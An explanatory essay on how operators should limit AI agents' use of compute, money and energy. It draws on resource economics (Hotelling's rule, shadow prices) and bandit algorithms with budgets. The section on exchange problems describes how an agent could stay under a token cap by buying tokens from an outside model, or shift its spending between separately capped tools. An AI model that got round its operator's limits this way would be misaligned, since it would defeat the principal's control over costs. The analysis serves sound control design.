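# Treating depletable and renewable resources differently in limits on AI agents

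## Compute, money and energy: which resources run out and which come back

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent asked to find out why a website is slow may search the logs, write a test, rent three machines to run it on, pay for a commercial monitoring service and keep working through the night. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes an agent, which pursues a goal, from an ordinary software process, which executes a program. Because an agent works out its steps while it runs, nobody knows beforehand how much compute, money and energy it will use.

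An agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation whose resources it uses. Those resources are mainly compute, money and energy. Compute means processor time, memory and storage; for language models, people often count it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Operators limit all of these, and *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes what can happen without limits. In late 2025, an engineering team ran a research system of four agents with no budget or stopping condition. Two of the agents fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days, and the team learned of it from a $47,000 bill.

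Consuming a resource differs from acquiring a supply of it. An agent that runs a job for an hour on a rented machine consumes an hour of processor time. An agent that signs a year's lease on the same machine, or opens an account that pays out every month, acquires control of a supply that will outlast the job. If the agent leaves the leased machine idle, it consumes almost nothing but still prevents anyone else from using the machine.

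The question is whether limits on an agent should depend on what becomes of a resource after the agent has used it. Suppose an agent can finish a job either with processor time on machines that would otherwise stand idle tonight, or with credits from a research grant that nobody plans to renew. Both routes have a list price of $200. The operator could

- treat all use alike, count $200 either way and let the agent choose;
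- charge more for what will not come back, for example by counting the grant credits at $300;
- cap it, so that the agent may draw $500 of credits over the whole project and no more;
- forbid it, and keep the agent off the grant altogether.

No published study appears to address exactly this question. Resource economics, spacecraft planning and recent work on agent budgets each cover part of it, so any answer relies to some degree on results obtained for other purposes.

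### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as a bank balance on the first of March. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as a monthly wage. The economist Herman Daly illustrates the difference with cattle in *Use and Abuse of the ‘Natural Capital’ Concept* (2014). The herd is the stock, and the yearly increase it can sustain is the flow. A farmer with 100 animals and a natural increase of ten a year can sell ten every year and still own 100.

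A depletable resource has a fixed stock, so each unit used is unavailable for any later purpose. A renewable resource has a stock or an allowance that comes back over time, at a limited rate. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Renewable energy explained* defines renewable sources as naturally replenishing but flow-limited. Sunlight, for example, will last for centuries, but only a limited amount is available on any given afternoon.

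Some renewable resources cannot be stored. Farley (2012), in *Ecosystem services*, contrasts a forest's timber with its filtering of water. People can fell a million trees in one year or 100,000 a year for ten years, and trees left alone for a decade will still be there. But if nobody uses the forest's filtering for a month, no extra filtering is available afterward. Capacity that is lost unless someone uses it at the time is perishable capacity, and an idle processor is the clearest example in computing.

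Engineers who write planning software have long had to distinguish these kinds of resource, because a plan that confuses them fails. *Using ASPEN to Automate EO-1 Activity Planning*, by Sherwood, Govindjee and colleagues, describes a planner for an Earth-imaging satellite due for launch in 1999. The satellite's solar array supplies 600 watts and counts as non-depletable, so an activity reserves a share of that power only while it runs. The battery, data recorder and propellant count as depletable, so whatever an activity reserves from them stays reserved until the end of the planning period. The planner puts all three in the same class even though the satellite can recharge the battery and empty the recorder but can't replace its 15 kilograms of propellant.

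Eight activities that each need 80 watts, run one after another, never draw more than 80 of the solar array's 600 watts at once. If an engineer mislabels the array as depletable, the planner subtracts 80 watts for each activity and rejects the eighth, because the total would be 640. Mislabeling propellant as renewable is worse, because the planner would count the propellant as restored after every burn until the tank was empty.

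Whether a budget renews also affects whether it guarantees that an agent will stop. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves that an agent with a starting budget *R*, no replenishment and a cost of at least *c* per step can take at most *R*/*c* steps, rounded down. This is because at most *R* − *Nc* remains after *N* steps, and the remainder cannot be negative. With $100 and a minimum of five cents a step, the agent halts within 2,000 steps. If $10 is added each day, the limit after *T* days is 2,000 + 200*T* steps, which grows indefinitely. Banu points out that a budget no longer guarantees stopping if it regenerates or leaves some steps free of charge, so the operator then needs a separate stopping rule. A renewing allowance limits how fast an agent works, but not how much it does in total. The two agents that ran for eleven days would have reached a fixed budget's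 limit on the first day or two, whereas a daily allowance might have kept them going, more cheaply, for months.

### Running out and being beyond repair

Use of a resource is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect without giving up more than the principal would accept. Irreversible use often also uses up a depletable resource, as it does with the propellant, but either can happen without the other.

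A fixed grant is depletable, but spending it may still be reversible, because the funder can top it up. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014), a survey, calls a resource "renewable consumable" if it can be refilled and "disposable consumable" if it cannot. Planners behave differently in the two cases. In *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains* (2014), a planetary rover has an initial allocation that is never replenished, and it can take no further action once that runs out. In *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*, Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021) instead give their agent places where it can refill to full capacity. Their algorithm lets the agent work until its supply is too low to continue safely, then sends it to refill. Here the irreversible event is getting stranded on the way, since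 spent fuel can be replaced.

The reverse case is a renewable resource that somebody destroys. Fish and trees reproduce, but only while enough of them remain. Farley's example is the passenger pigeon, once the most abundant bird on the planet, which bred in enormous colonies. Once the colonies fell below some critical size, deaths may have outnumbered births even if all hunting had stopped. (How fast one may draw on a renewing stock is a problem in its own right.)

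Some computing actions are irreversible even though they deplete no resource. For example, an agent short of disk space might delete the only copy of a dataset, which frees storage but permanently loses the data. A rule that tracks only whether a resource will return would allow this deletion, so an operator has to check separately whether anyone can undo what the agent did with the resource.

### Compute

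When a processor that the principal owns sits idle overnight, the unused time is lost. An agent that holds back from using those hours saves no processor time for later, so a strict limit on them protects very little. *Approximation algorithm for resource-constrained project scheduling problems with net present value objective* (2022) describes this case with "non-cumulative" constraints, under which whatever a period leaves unused adds nothing to the next.

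A busy processor draws more electricity than an idle one, and chips also wear out. *Formalizing Resources for Planning*, by Bedrax-Weiss, McGann and Ramakrishnan at NASA's Ames Research Center, offers the nearest formal treatment of this wear. It classes a battery whose capacity declines over the years as a resource of variable capacity. A chip is similar over a long enough period, since it slowly wears out even though its available hours renew daily. But chips also age when unused and become obsolete as newer ones appear, so only part of a chip's decline should be attributed to the hours an agent used. That part is probably small for a single job but worth counting for a fleet running at full capacity.

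Accounting for other users is harder. An agent can use an hour of machine time without depriving anyone only if nobody else wants it, and a reservation keeps others from using the machine even when it sits idle. Bedrax-Weiss and colleagues give the example of six people at a restaurant table for ten, where no one else can use the four empty seats. Similarly, in the satellite planner, an activity that reserves the processor keeps every other activity from using it until the reservation ends. If an agent reserves ten machines for a day and does six machine-hours of work, it has withheld 240 machine-hours from other users, but it will look frugal if only consumption is measured.

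Storage and memory follow a third pattern, in which use doesn't deplete the resource but makes part of it unavailable until the holder releases it. Bedrax-Weiss and colleagues call such resources reusable. One example is the room in a space shuttle's cargo bay, which is free again once somebody takes the cargo out. Cloud providers have different kinds of quota for use that resets with time and for use that persists until release.

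All of this describes compute from the point of view of the machines' owner, who loses any hour left idle. But many agents run on rented machines, and the principal is billed for the time. For the principal, whether compute is renewable depends on whether the money spent on it will be replaced.

### Money

An agent's fixed grant is a depletable resource. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment in which one AI agent tries to improve AI models, the experimenter sets a total budget and the software charges data, training and evaluation against it. When the budget is gone, the agent can do nothing that costs money, and the software stops any unfinished training run.

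Money is a renewable resource for an agent that earns an income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a stage of autonomy at which an agent holds its own funds, buys its own computing and storage, and breaks even. Breaking even means E[*R*] ≥ *C*, where E[*R*] is expected revenue over a day or a week and *C* is the cost of operating over the same period (model calls, tools, server rental, transaction fees and failed attempts). Banu's bound no longer applies once this condition holds, because the budget regenerates. An agent that earns $12 a day and costs $10 a day to run has no financial reason to stop. It still runs on a particular server or account, so whoever shuts that down can disable the agent regardless of its balance.

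Most budgets fall between depletable and renewable. For example, a department receives its funds quarterly, or a project gets its second payment after a review. *An overview of some single machine scheduling problems* (2024) treats money and fuel as "non-renewable" resources that arrive in instalments. At every moment, the total consumed by the jobs started so far may not exceed the total received so far. If a $300 grant arrives in three monthly instalments of $100, an agent cannot start a $150 job until the second month. A limit on the total alone would allow the job in the first month, while a limit of $100 a month with no carryover would never allow it.

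Whether a principal can get money back after a payment depends on the payment method and on what the money bought. A buyer can dispute a card payment, and the card network may return the money. A buyer who pays in cryptocurrency normally gets the money back only if the recipient chooses to return it. Agents now use both methods. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a scheme in which a person approves each request and the agent then receives a single-use card or a similar payment token. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, has announced wallets from which agents make very small payments in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track an ordinary currency, up to a maximum that the owner sets. Approval before payment makes sense when the payment is hard to reverse, but it takes a person's time at each purchase, and Stripe plans to let people set spending limits instead.

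The amount of a resource available is a poor substitute for a limit on spending it. Fireblocks, a firm that provides wallets for digital assets, warns developers about this in its documentation, *x402 agent spending controls*. Its software can check that a wallet holds enough for a payment, but a funded wallet pays whatever price the seller quotes unless the owner has written a rule against it.

### Energy

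Whether using electricity depletes anything depends on how it is generated and stored, even if the same power is available from the socket the next hour. A solar panel's output is perishable, since sunlight that goes unused at noon can't be used at midnight. A battery turns that output into a small stock that the agent can drain and the sun can refill, though the battery gradually wears. If the electricity comes from burning gas, the fuel is gone on any timescale that matters to a principal.

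Renewable sources supplied 8.24 of the 93.59 quadrillion British thermal units of primary energy that the United States consumed in 2023, according to the Energy Information Administration. That is about 9%, compared with 38% for petroleum and 36% for natural gas. These figures include fuel for cars and furnaces, so they don't show the energy mix at a particular data centre. Even the local mix can mislead, because the effect of running one more job depends on which plant runs harder to power it. On a windy night, the power may come from wind turbines that would otherwise have been switched off, so that no other plant has to run harder.

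Farley explains that when people release waste faster than natural systems absorb it, the waste builds up as a stock. Generating a kilowatt-hour at a gas plant therefore depletes a stock of fuel and adds to a stock of carbon dioxide. That carbon dioxide keeps building up even if the agent's power allowance resets every hour, so an operator who cares about lasting effects has to count emissions as well as label the electricity supply.

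### Whose stock, and over what period

Whether compute, money or energy counts as running out or coming back depends on whose point of view is taken. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) passes on an anecdote about a student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget. The provider's processors were available again a moment later, and the student may have noticed nothing until the work stopped, but for the course a limited supply had run out. The table applies the same test to four kinds of use.

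| What the agent uses | For the agent | For the principal | For society |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idle hour on the principal's own machine | Part of today's allowance | Some electricity and a little wear | Electricity and its emissions |
| $100 from a fixed grant | Gone | Gone, short of a refund or a top-up | A transfer to the seller; the real cost is whatever the seller used up |
| This month's token allowance | A stock until the reset | A flow that returns next month | Processor time and electricity |
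| A kilowatt-hour from a gas plant | Available again next hour | A small item on the bill | Less fuel, more carbon dioxide |

Unlike electricity or processor time, money isn't used up for society as a whole when someone spends it, because it only changes hands. The looping agents cost their team $47,000, which went to the companies that sold the computing. Society lost eleven days of electricity and processor time, though the processor time counts as a loss only if somebody else would have used it.

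The same shift happens inside a system of several agents. Under Ye and Tan's scheme, a coordinating agent divides its budget among sub-agents, and whatever a sub-agent leaves unspent returns to a shared pool. Suppose the total is 100,000 tokens, with 10,000 in the pool and 30,000 for each of three sub-agents. If the first finishes after using 12,000, its unspent 18,000 raise the pool to 28,000. The pool may then replenish the budget of a sub-agent that runs short, but the coordinator's total has only fallen, from 100,000 tokens to 88,000.

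Whether a resource counts as renewable also depends on the period being planned for. The textbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) defines a renewable resource as one whose capacity is available anew in each period, and a non-renewable one as available only once for the whole planning horizon. Similarly, Bedrax-Weiss and colleagues class ammunition as consumable under a plan of attack that rules out resupply. A monthly allowance of a million tokens is a fixed stock for a job due on Friday, but a flow of twelve million a year for the department that pays. An agent with a short task will therefore tend to treat as a stock what its long-lived principal treats as a flow. It may also treat capacity as free while emissions from its use accumulate for society.

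For most limits, the sensible default seems to be to judge depletion by the principal's stock over the principal's planning period, since the principal bears the loss and can usually measure it. This default leaves out emissions and the users displaced by a reservation, because neither appears in the principal's accounts unless someone charges the principal for them.

### The exchange problem

Classifying resources as depletable or renewable is less useful for setting limits when an agent can exchange one kind for the other. An agent that can spend money can turn a fixed grant into processor-hours, electricity, storage or the use of another company's model, and so stay within a limit on one resource by drawing on another.

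Ye and Tan's framework puts a separate cap on each resource, and reaching any one of them ends the run. Their illustrative values include 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5.00 of external cost. Suppose the agent may call an outside language model that sells tokens at $1 per million. Then $5 buys five million tokens, fifty times the token cap, and the agent can get them in 50 calls of 100,000 each. If the token counter covers only the agent's own model, the agent can do this without exceeding any cap, so the token cap does little to limit its total token use. The framework's contracts also list the tools an agent may use, so they can rule out the outside model, but then the restriction comes from the tool list rather than the token cap.

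An agent can also trade one resource for another without buying anything. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, separate an agent's internal budget, the tokens it uses for its own reasoning, from the external budget its actions commit, such as money, time or inventory. Their simulated warehouse links several external budgets. Holding more goods raises revenue but takes up space, and borrowing provides cash now but requires repayment later. Credit can therefore make a stock look like a flow for a while. Tokens can also be traded for people's time. Bhati (2026) observes in *Beyond Code Generation* that the model's bill is easy to see in software development, while the other costs are spread across tests, repeated attempts, rework and reviewers' attention. A tight token limit could thus save tokens by sending worse code to human reviewers, whose time also can't be stored for later use.

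Showing the agent its balances does not prevent any of this. The tracker in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) displays the used and remaining budget for each tool separately, so that the agent can adapt its strategy. This helps the agent use its budgets sensibly, but it also shows which tools have budget to spare. That is useful if the operator is content for the agent to shift its use from one tool to another, but unhelpful if the separate limits were meant to prevent such shifts.

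The alternative is a single budget for everything, as in *RSIGym*. An agent gains nothing by moving costs from data to training if both come out of the same sum. But a single budget needs an exchange rate between resources, and for irreversible use there may not be one. Farley reports a long dispute among economists over whether human-made goods can replace what nature provides, and a similar question applies to an agent's resources. Money can replace a processor-hour almost exactly, a lost month only in part, and the only copy of a dataset not at all. Foster lists risk, meaning the probability of an unrecoverable error, as a separate budget beside money, time and compute, and adds that enforcement after the fact may come too late. Deleting the dataset might cost a hundredth of a cent in computing, so any spending limit that lets the agent work at all would also allow the deletion.

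Even where a rate exists, it can be the wrong one. The market price of a unit from a fixed stock is what the seller charges for it today. Using the unit also deprives the principal of whatever it would have been worth later. Economists call this extra loss scarcity rent, and an agent that compares only list prices will leave it out.

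## What using up an irreplaceable unit costs

The standard way to work out scarcity rent comes from the economist Harold Hotelling's 1931 paper "The Economics of Exhaustible Resources." Hotelling was answering conservationists who claimed that unregulated markets would use up minerals too quickly. He argued that a competitive market would extract a fixed stock at the best rate for society (Livernois 2009, *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*). This result requires the interest rate to match the rate at which society discounts the future, and the market to have no other faults, such as uncompensated pollution or incomplete property rights. The condition behind his argument applies to anyone who owns a fixed stock and can choose when to use it, including the principal of an AI agent.

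### Hotelling's rule

Suppose a mine owner can sell a tonne of ore for $50 and spends $30 digging it up. The remaining $20 is the scarcity rent. If she sells now and invests the $20 at 5%, she has $21 next year. She could instead leave the ore in the ground and sell it then.

If mine owners expect to clear more than $21 next year, they hold ore back, and the smaller supply pushes up today's price. If they expect less, they sell now and today's price falls. The price settles only when both choices pay the same, so next year's rent has to be $21. In symbols, with price *p*, extraction cost *c* per tonne and interest rate *r*:

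*p*(next year) − *c* = (1 + *r*) × (*p*(this year) − *c*)

Under Hotelling's rule, the rent on a fixed stock, meaning its price minus the extraction cost, rises at the rate of interest. The price rises more slowly because the digging cost stays at $30. In the first year it goes from $50 to $51, an increase of 2%. After ten years the rent is $32.58 and the price is $62.58. Lin and Wagner (2007) call this rent the shadow price of the stock and treat it as a measure of scarcity.

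A principal doesn't usually sell an agent's grant credits, so no market sets their price. But the same condition holds for a principal who wants the most benefit from the stock. If the last credit spent this year would do more good next year, even after discounting, the principal gains by saving it. Under the best plan, saving another credit would bring no gain.

### Ten units over two years

Suppose an agent has ten units of grant credit to cover this year and next. Within each year, each unit does less good than the one before, because the agent does the most valuable work first. Once it has used *q* units in a year, the marginal benefit (the gain from a little more) is 10 − *q*. The principal discounts at 10%, so a benefit of 1.10 next year counts the same as 1.00 now. Drawing on the credit costs nothing.

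If the agent uses *q* units this year, 10 − *q* remain, and next year's marginal benefit is 10 − (10 − *q*), which is just *q*. The best plan makes the last unit equally valuable in both years, after discounting:

10 − *q* = *q* / 1.1

The solution is *q* = 11/2.1, so the agent uses 5.24 units this year and 4.76 next year. The shadow price is 4.76 this year and 5.24 next year, a rise of 10%, as Hotelling's rule requires.

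An operator could carry out this plan by charging the agent 4.76 per unit this year, measured on the same scale as the benefits. The agent would then stop at 5.24 units, because any further unit would add less benefit than the charge. Without a charge, an agent that considers only this year's work uses all ten units, because it stops only when another unit would add no benefit. The total benefit is then 50, compared with 71.65 (in today's terms) under the best plan. Splitting the stock five and five, which ignores interest, gives 71.59. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from charging something for the later use, and very little from getting the discount rate right.

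The table compares this stock with a larger one and with two allowances that renew each year but don't carry over.

| Supply | Use this year, then next | Shadow price this year, then next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units for both years together | 5.24, then 4.76 | 4.76, then 5.24 |
| 25 units for both years together | 10, then 10 | 0, then 0 |
| 10 units each year, no carryover | 10, then 10 | 0, then 0 |
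| 5 units each year, no carryover | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 |

A resource has a shadow price because it is scarce, whether or not it is renewable. This year, the renewable allowance of five units has a higher shadow price than the irreplaceable stock of ten, and the irreplaceable stock of 25 has a shadow price of zero because the agent has no use for more than 20. A rule that always set a higher shadow price for depletable resources would get both cases wrong.

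Depletability matters because it ties this year's charge to next year's needs. Suppose the operator learns that next year's work will be more valuable, with a marginal benefit of 14 − *q*. With the fixed stock of ten, the best plan becomes 3.33 units now and 6.67 later, and this year's charge jumps from 4.76 to 6.67. With five units a year and no carryover, this year's charge stays at 5, because nothing the agent does now can change next year's supply. The operator can price that allowance by looking at current demand alone, but needs a forecast to price the stock. (A fishery also links one year to the next, because its regrowth depends on how many fish remain.)

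### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that everyone knows the size of the stock. Suppose the funder unexpectedly adds four units at the start of the second year. The agent then has 8.76 units left, and the shadow price drops to 1.24 instead of rising to 5.24. If the operator had known about the addition in advance, the right charge in the first year would have been 2.86. Such mistakes can be very large. In 1987, the U.S. Geological Survey estimated no more than a 5% chance that 222 billion barrels of oil remained to be discovered and developed. Livernois calculates that the world produced 478 billion barrels over the next two decades, and it still had more than 1,000 billion in proved reserves.

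The discount rate is also uncertain, though interest itself hardly matters for most agents. Interest of 10% a year is about 0.2% a week, so the charge on a stock that has to last six weeks should stay almost flat. The chance that the stock will be useless later matters more. If the project has a one-in-three chance of ending after the first year, next year's benefits count for a third less, and this year's charge falls from 4.76 to 3.77. If the credits expire at the end of the first year, the ten units work like a one-year allowance, and the charge is zero.

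Extraction costs are rarely constant in mining. Firms tend to use the cheapest deposits first, and pressure in an oil field declines as the oil comes out. Using a unit today then also makes the remaining units more expensive to extract, so scarcity rent rises more slowly than the interest rate and may eventually fall. Livernois adds that the world will probably never physically run out of any mineral, because extraction stops once it costs more than buyers will pay, at which point the rent is zero. The simple rule fits agents' budgets better than it fits mining, since the last dollar of a grant is as easy to spend as the first.

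Substitutes limit the charge for using a unit of the stock. Suppose the agent can buy equivalent units elsewhere for 3 each in either year. No unit of the stock can then be worth more than 3 next year, or more than 2.73 this year after discounting. The right charge for this year therefore falls from 4.76 to 2.73, even though the stock is just as exhaustible as before. The agent uses 7.27 units of its own this year, then uses the remaining 2.73 next year and buys 4.27 more. Economists call such a substitute a backstop, and Livernois notes that technical progress that makes the backstop cheaper also lowers the price of the exhaustible resource today.

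### Metals, fuels and timber

Mineral prices have not shown the steady rise that the simple rule predicts. In 1963, Barnett and Morse published the first systematic study, covering 1870 to 1957, and found no clear upward trend even though extraction had accelerated for decades. The longest continuous records, for lead, coal and gold, show average price increases of 0.07%, 0.13% and 0.16% a year since 1650, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *The optimal extraction of exhaustible resources*. Price growth for the 11 commodities it covers never matched the return on U.S. Treasury securities.

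In 1982, Margaret Slade found that many prices fell until the 1960s and then began to rise. This would fit Hotelling's rule if better technology had at first lowered prices more than scarcity raised them, but less afterward. Later work cast doubt on this pattern. Livernois treats a 2006 study by Lee, List and Strazicich as the best evidence on price trends. They found trends interrupted by sudden jumps, more of them downward than upward, with no pattern common to all 11 metals and fuels. From 2001 to 2007, most of these prices rose by 16% to 38% a year, far too fast for the rule to explain.

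Flat prices don't refute Hotelling's rule, because the rule concerns the rent, and a price also includes the cost of extraction. Lin and Wagner tested whether technical progress and the depletion of the best deposits had cancelled each other out between 1970 and 2004, and could not reject that hypothesis. Livernois simulated a market in which the rule holds exactly, then added falling costs, four unexpected discoveries and random noise. He thinks an economist who saw only the first half of the resulting prices would struggle to find any sign of the rule.

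Researchers have therefore tried to measure the rent itself, and their results mostly don't support the rule. Farrow used confidential monthly records from one underground mine to estimate the interest rate that its rents implied, and repeatedly got a negative number. Young studied 14 Canadian copper mines and also found behaviour inconsistent with the rule. Cairns estimated the rent on Canadian nickel at no more than 5% of the metal's value. Such a low rent may not be surprising, since known reserves were about 70 times annual extraction, a large stock like the 25 units in the table.

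The rule fit old-growth timber in the U.S. Pacific Northwest much better. Trees several hundred years old are effectively non-renewable. Logging firms bid at auction for the right to cut them, so the winning bid is close to a direct measure of scarcity rent. Livernois and two colleagues found that these bids implied an interest rate of 8.6%, which is plausible. The bids were volatile, so the test could easily have missed a departure from the rule. Livernois suggests that timber fits better partly because bidders' estimates of the remaining stock and its quality probably changed little, whereas miners keep revising theirs.

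He concludes overall that scarcity rent may have been the least important influence on mineral prices so far, but he still regards the rule as what follows when owners look ahead and try to maximise the value of what they own. That seems to be the right way to use the rule for agents, because a principal needs to know what a credit used today would have been worth later, even if the rule doesn't describe the copper market. A grant of known size is also closer to a stand of old trees than to an unexplored ore body. This is an inference from the timber result, since none of these studies involves an agent or a computing budget. A top-up or a cheaper substitute would upset the calculation for a grant much as it does for a mine.

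In the simplest version of Hotelling's model, a mineral reserve is worth its size multiplied by today's net price, but buyers of oil and gas reserves have often paid only about half that. One explanation is that falling pressure and regulation limit how fast a well can produce. Prepaid computing credit with a low hourly limit can be overvalued in the same way, because the agent can't use it all when it would be most valuable.

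### Saving money while AI gets cheaper

An agent that spends money on AI models has the unusual option of buying the same work later at a lower price. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question with an OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

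At the average rate of decline, a job that costs $100 today will cost $53 in three months and less than $8 in a year. The principal should wait three months if the delay does less than $47 of harm, and a year if it does less than about $92. The principal can probably wait to index a backlog of old documents, but not to fix a fault in a live website. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when models first reach that level, but by only 32% a quarter two years later, so waiting saves less on routine work that older models can already do.

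Falling prices have the opposite effect when next year's work is separate from this year's. If the stock in the two-year example is instead $10, and a unit of work costs $1 this year and a thirteenth of that next year, the best plan is to spend $9.24 this year. The remaining 76 cents buys 9.9 units of work next year, nearly as much as the agent can use. The shadow price of a dollar today drops from 4.76 to 0.76. Falling prices are therefore a reason to postpone work that can wait and to spend more freely on work that can't. This assumes that next year's needs stay the same. If cheaper AI makes new kinds of work worthwhile, a saved dollar is worth more than 0.76.

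The 13-fold figure may also be the wrong one for an agent's bill. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) uses posted prices for 3,208 models to estimate that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Zhu also finds that the buyer's price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The measured rate also depends on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

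These estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Roodman's figure is for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. A principal can get that saving by holding the standard of work fixed and switching to the cheapest model that meets it. A principal whose agent always uses the newest reasoning model may save nothing by waiting, and should treat a money budget much like the ten units in the original example.

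### Learning the price from experience

So far the principal has known what later units would be worth. An agent handling requests as they arrive seldom knows this, so it has to estimate the shadow price while using up the stock.

Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013) gave this problem a general form in *Bandits with Knapsacks*. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It has to try each option often enough to judge it without wasting too many turns on bad ones. In the version with knapsacks, each choice also consumes several resources, each with a fixed budget, and the process stops as soon as the learner exceeds any one of those budgets.

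The best policy may be a mixture of options. Suppose an agent has 100 prepaid calls with each of three data providers, and every call is worth 1. It gets 100 before the process stops if it sticks to one provider, and 300 if it rotates among all three. An algorithm that searches only for the single best option would miss two-thirds of the value.

One of the algorithms that Badanidiyuru and colleagues propose keeps a running price for each resource and raises the prices of those it has used heavily. Each round, it makes an optimistic estimate of every option's payoff and consumption, and picks the one with the best payoff for its cost at current prices. The optimism leads it to try options it knows little about. With *m* options, a smallest budget of *B* and a best achievable total of OPT, its expected shortfall is roughly

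√(*m* × OPT) + OPT × √(*m*/*B*)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With ten options and a smallest budget of 1,000 units, the second term is about 10% of the best total. With 100,000 units it is about 1%. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Every trial of a poor option uses up stock that the agent never gets back, so learning the right price is relatively expensive when the budget is small. The result also assumes that payoffs and consumption follow the same probabilities throughout, which will not hold if an agent's work changes from month to month.

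### How the price adjusts

Chiefari, Stradi and Marchesi (2026), in *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*, study a similar problem in which the agent sees the payoff and consumption of every available action before it chooses. It still doesn't know what requests will come later. Their algorithm scores each action with a Lagrangian, a formula that turns a limit into a price:

score = payoff − λ × (consumption − ρ)

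Here ρ (rho) is the budget per round, and λ (lambda) is the algorithm's current estimate of the shadow price. With several resources, the formula subtracts one such term for each. The agent takes the action with the highest score. The algorithm then raises λ if the action consumed more than ρ and lowers it if the action consumed less, but never below zero.

Suppose an agent has 3,000 units for 10,000 requests, so its budget per request, ρ, is 0.3. It can answer each request with a large model, which has a payoff of 0.9 and consumes 0.5 units, or a small one, which has a payoff of 0.4 and consumes 0.1. The price, λ, starts at zero, so the agent begins with the large model. Each use exceeds the budget per request by 0.2 units, and the researchers' formula gives a learning rate of 0.05 in this case, so λ rises by 0.01 each time. After 125 requests, λ reaches 1.25, where the two models score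 the same. It then stays near that level, and the agent uses each model about half the time.

That mixture earns about 6,500 over the run. Always using the large model would exhaust the budget after 6,000 requests and earn 5,400, while always using the small one would earn 4,000 and leave two-thirds of the budget unspent. Over the first 125 requests, the agent uses 25 units more than its per-round budget allows, or less than 1% of the stock. The price then stays roughly constant because demand is steady and the interest rate is zero, which is consistent with Hotelling's rule.

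### Budgets that refill

In 2022, Kumar and Kleinberg extended the bandit problem to resources that an action can restore. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues built on that model in *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023). Like Chiefari and colleagues, they assume that the agent can always take a "void action", such as pausing, which earns nothing but restores at least an amount β (beta) of every resource. If β is zero, pausing need not restore anything, and the problem includes the ordinary fixed budget as a special case.

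Both groups then ask what an algorithm can guarantee if requests arrive in the worst possible order. Chiefari and colleagues compare it with an ideal agent that knows every request in advance and has no budget limit at all. Apart from an error term, their algorithm earns at least this fraction of the ideal total:

(ρ + β) / (1 + β)

The fraction comes from imagining an agent that takes the ideal action with probability α and otherwise pauses. The ideal action consumes at most one unit, and a pause restores β. Average consumption per round is therefore at most α − (1 − α)β, and setting this equal to the budget per round, ρ, gives α = (ρ + β)/(1 + β).

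With ρ at 0.3, the guaranteed fraction is 30% if β is 0 (nothing refills), 36% if β is 0.1, 53% if β is 0.5 and 65% if β is 1. Replenishment helps less when the starting budget is large. With ρ at 0.9, raising β from 0 to 0.5 increases the fraction only from 90% to 93%. Bernasconi and colleagues had already obtained the same formula for an agent that learns an action's payoff and consumption only after taking it, but they compare the agent with the best single action repeated throughout, which is an easier standard.

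The error term is large relative to the total in short runs. For one resource it is (2 + 12√*T*)/(ρ + β) over *T* rounds. Suppose ρ is 0.3, β is 0.5 and the ideal agent could earn 1 every round. Over a million rounds the guarantee is about 518,000, close to the full 53%. Over 1,000 rounds it is only 56, and over 500 nothing is guaranteed. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but the proof guarantees little for an agent that makes a few hundred decisions. The result is stronger when requests come from a fixed probability distribution. The error term is the same size, but the algorithm approaches the best total anyone could achieve within the budget, rather than a fraction of it.

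The algorithm doesn't need to know β, although not knowing it makes the error term about 50% larger in this example. Replenishment also lowers the upper bound on the algorithm's price, λ. Chiefari and colleagues prove that λ for a single resource never exceeds 4/(ρ + β). When ρ is 0.3, this bound is 13.3 if nothing refills and 5 if β is 0.5. The actual price may be lower than the bound, but the result gives some support for allowing a higher maximum charge on a stock than on a resource that refills.

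When any balance drops below one unit, the algorithm pauses and freezes its prices until the balance recovers. Otherwise each pause would be counted as frugal use, the price would fall, and the agent would overspend once it resumed. An operator who sets charges by hand could make the same mistake by seeing low use in a week when the agent had run out of allowance and concluding that the resource was plentiful.

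### When refilling one resource hides the loss of another

Chiefari and colleagues describe a further problem with actions that consume one resource and restore another. The score sums the terms for all resources, so a large credit for restoring one can outweigh the penalty for consuming the other.

Suppose an agent has a fixed grant and a processor allowance, each with a budget of 0.3 per round. Processor time has been short, so its price is 4. The agent has barely touched the grant, so the price of grant money is 1. One action spends 0.9 of the grant to buy 0.9 of processor time and has no payoff of its own. Its score is −1 × (0.9 − 0.3) − 4 × (−0.9 − 0.3), which is 4.2. A useful task with a payoff of 0.5 that uses 0.3 of each resource scores only 0.5, so the agent buys processor time.

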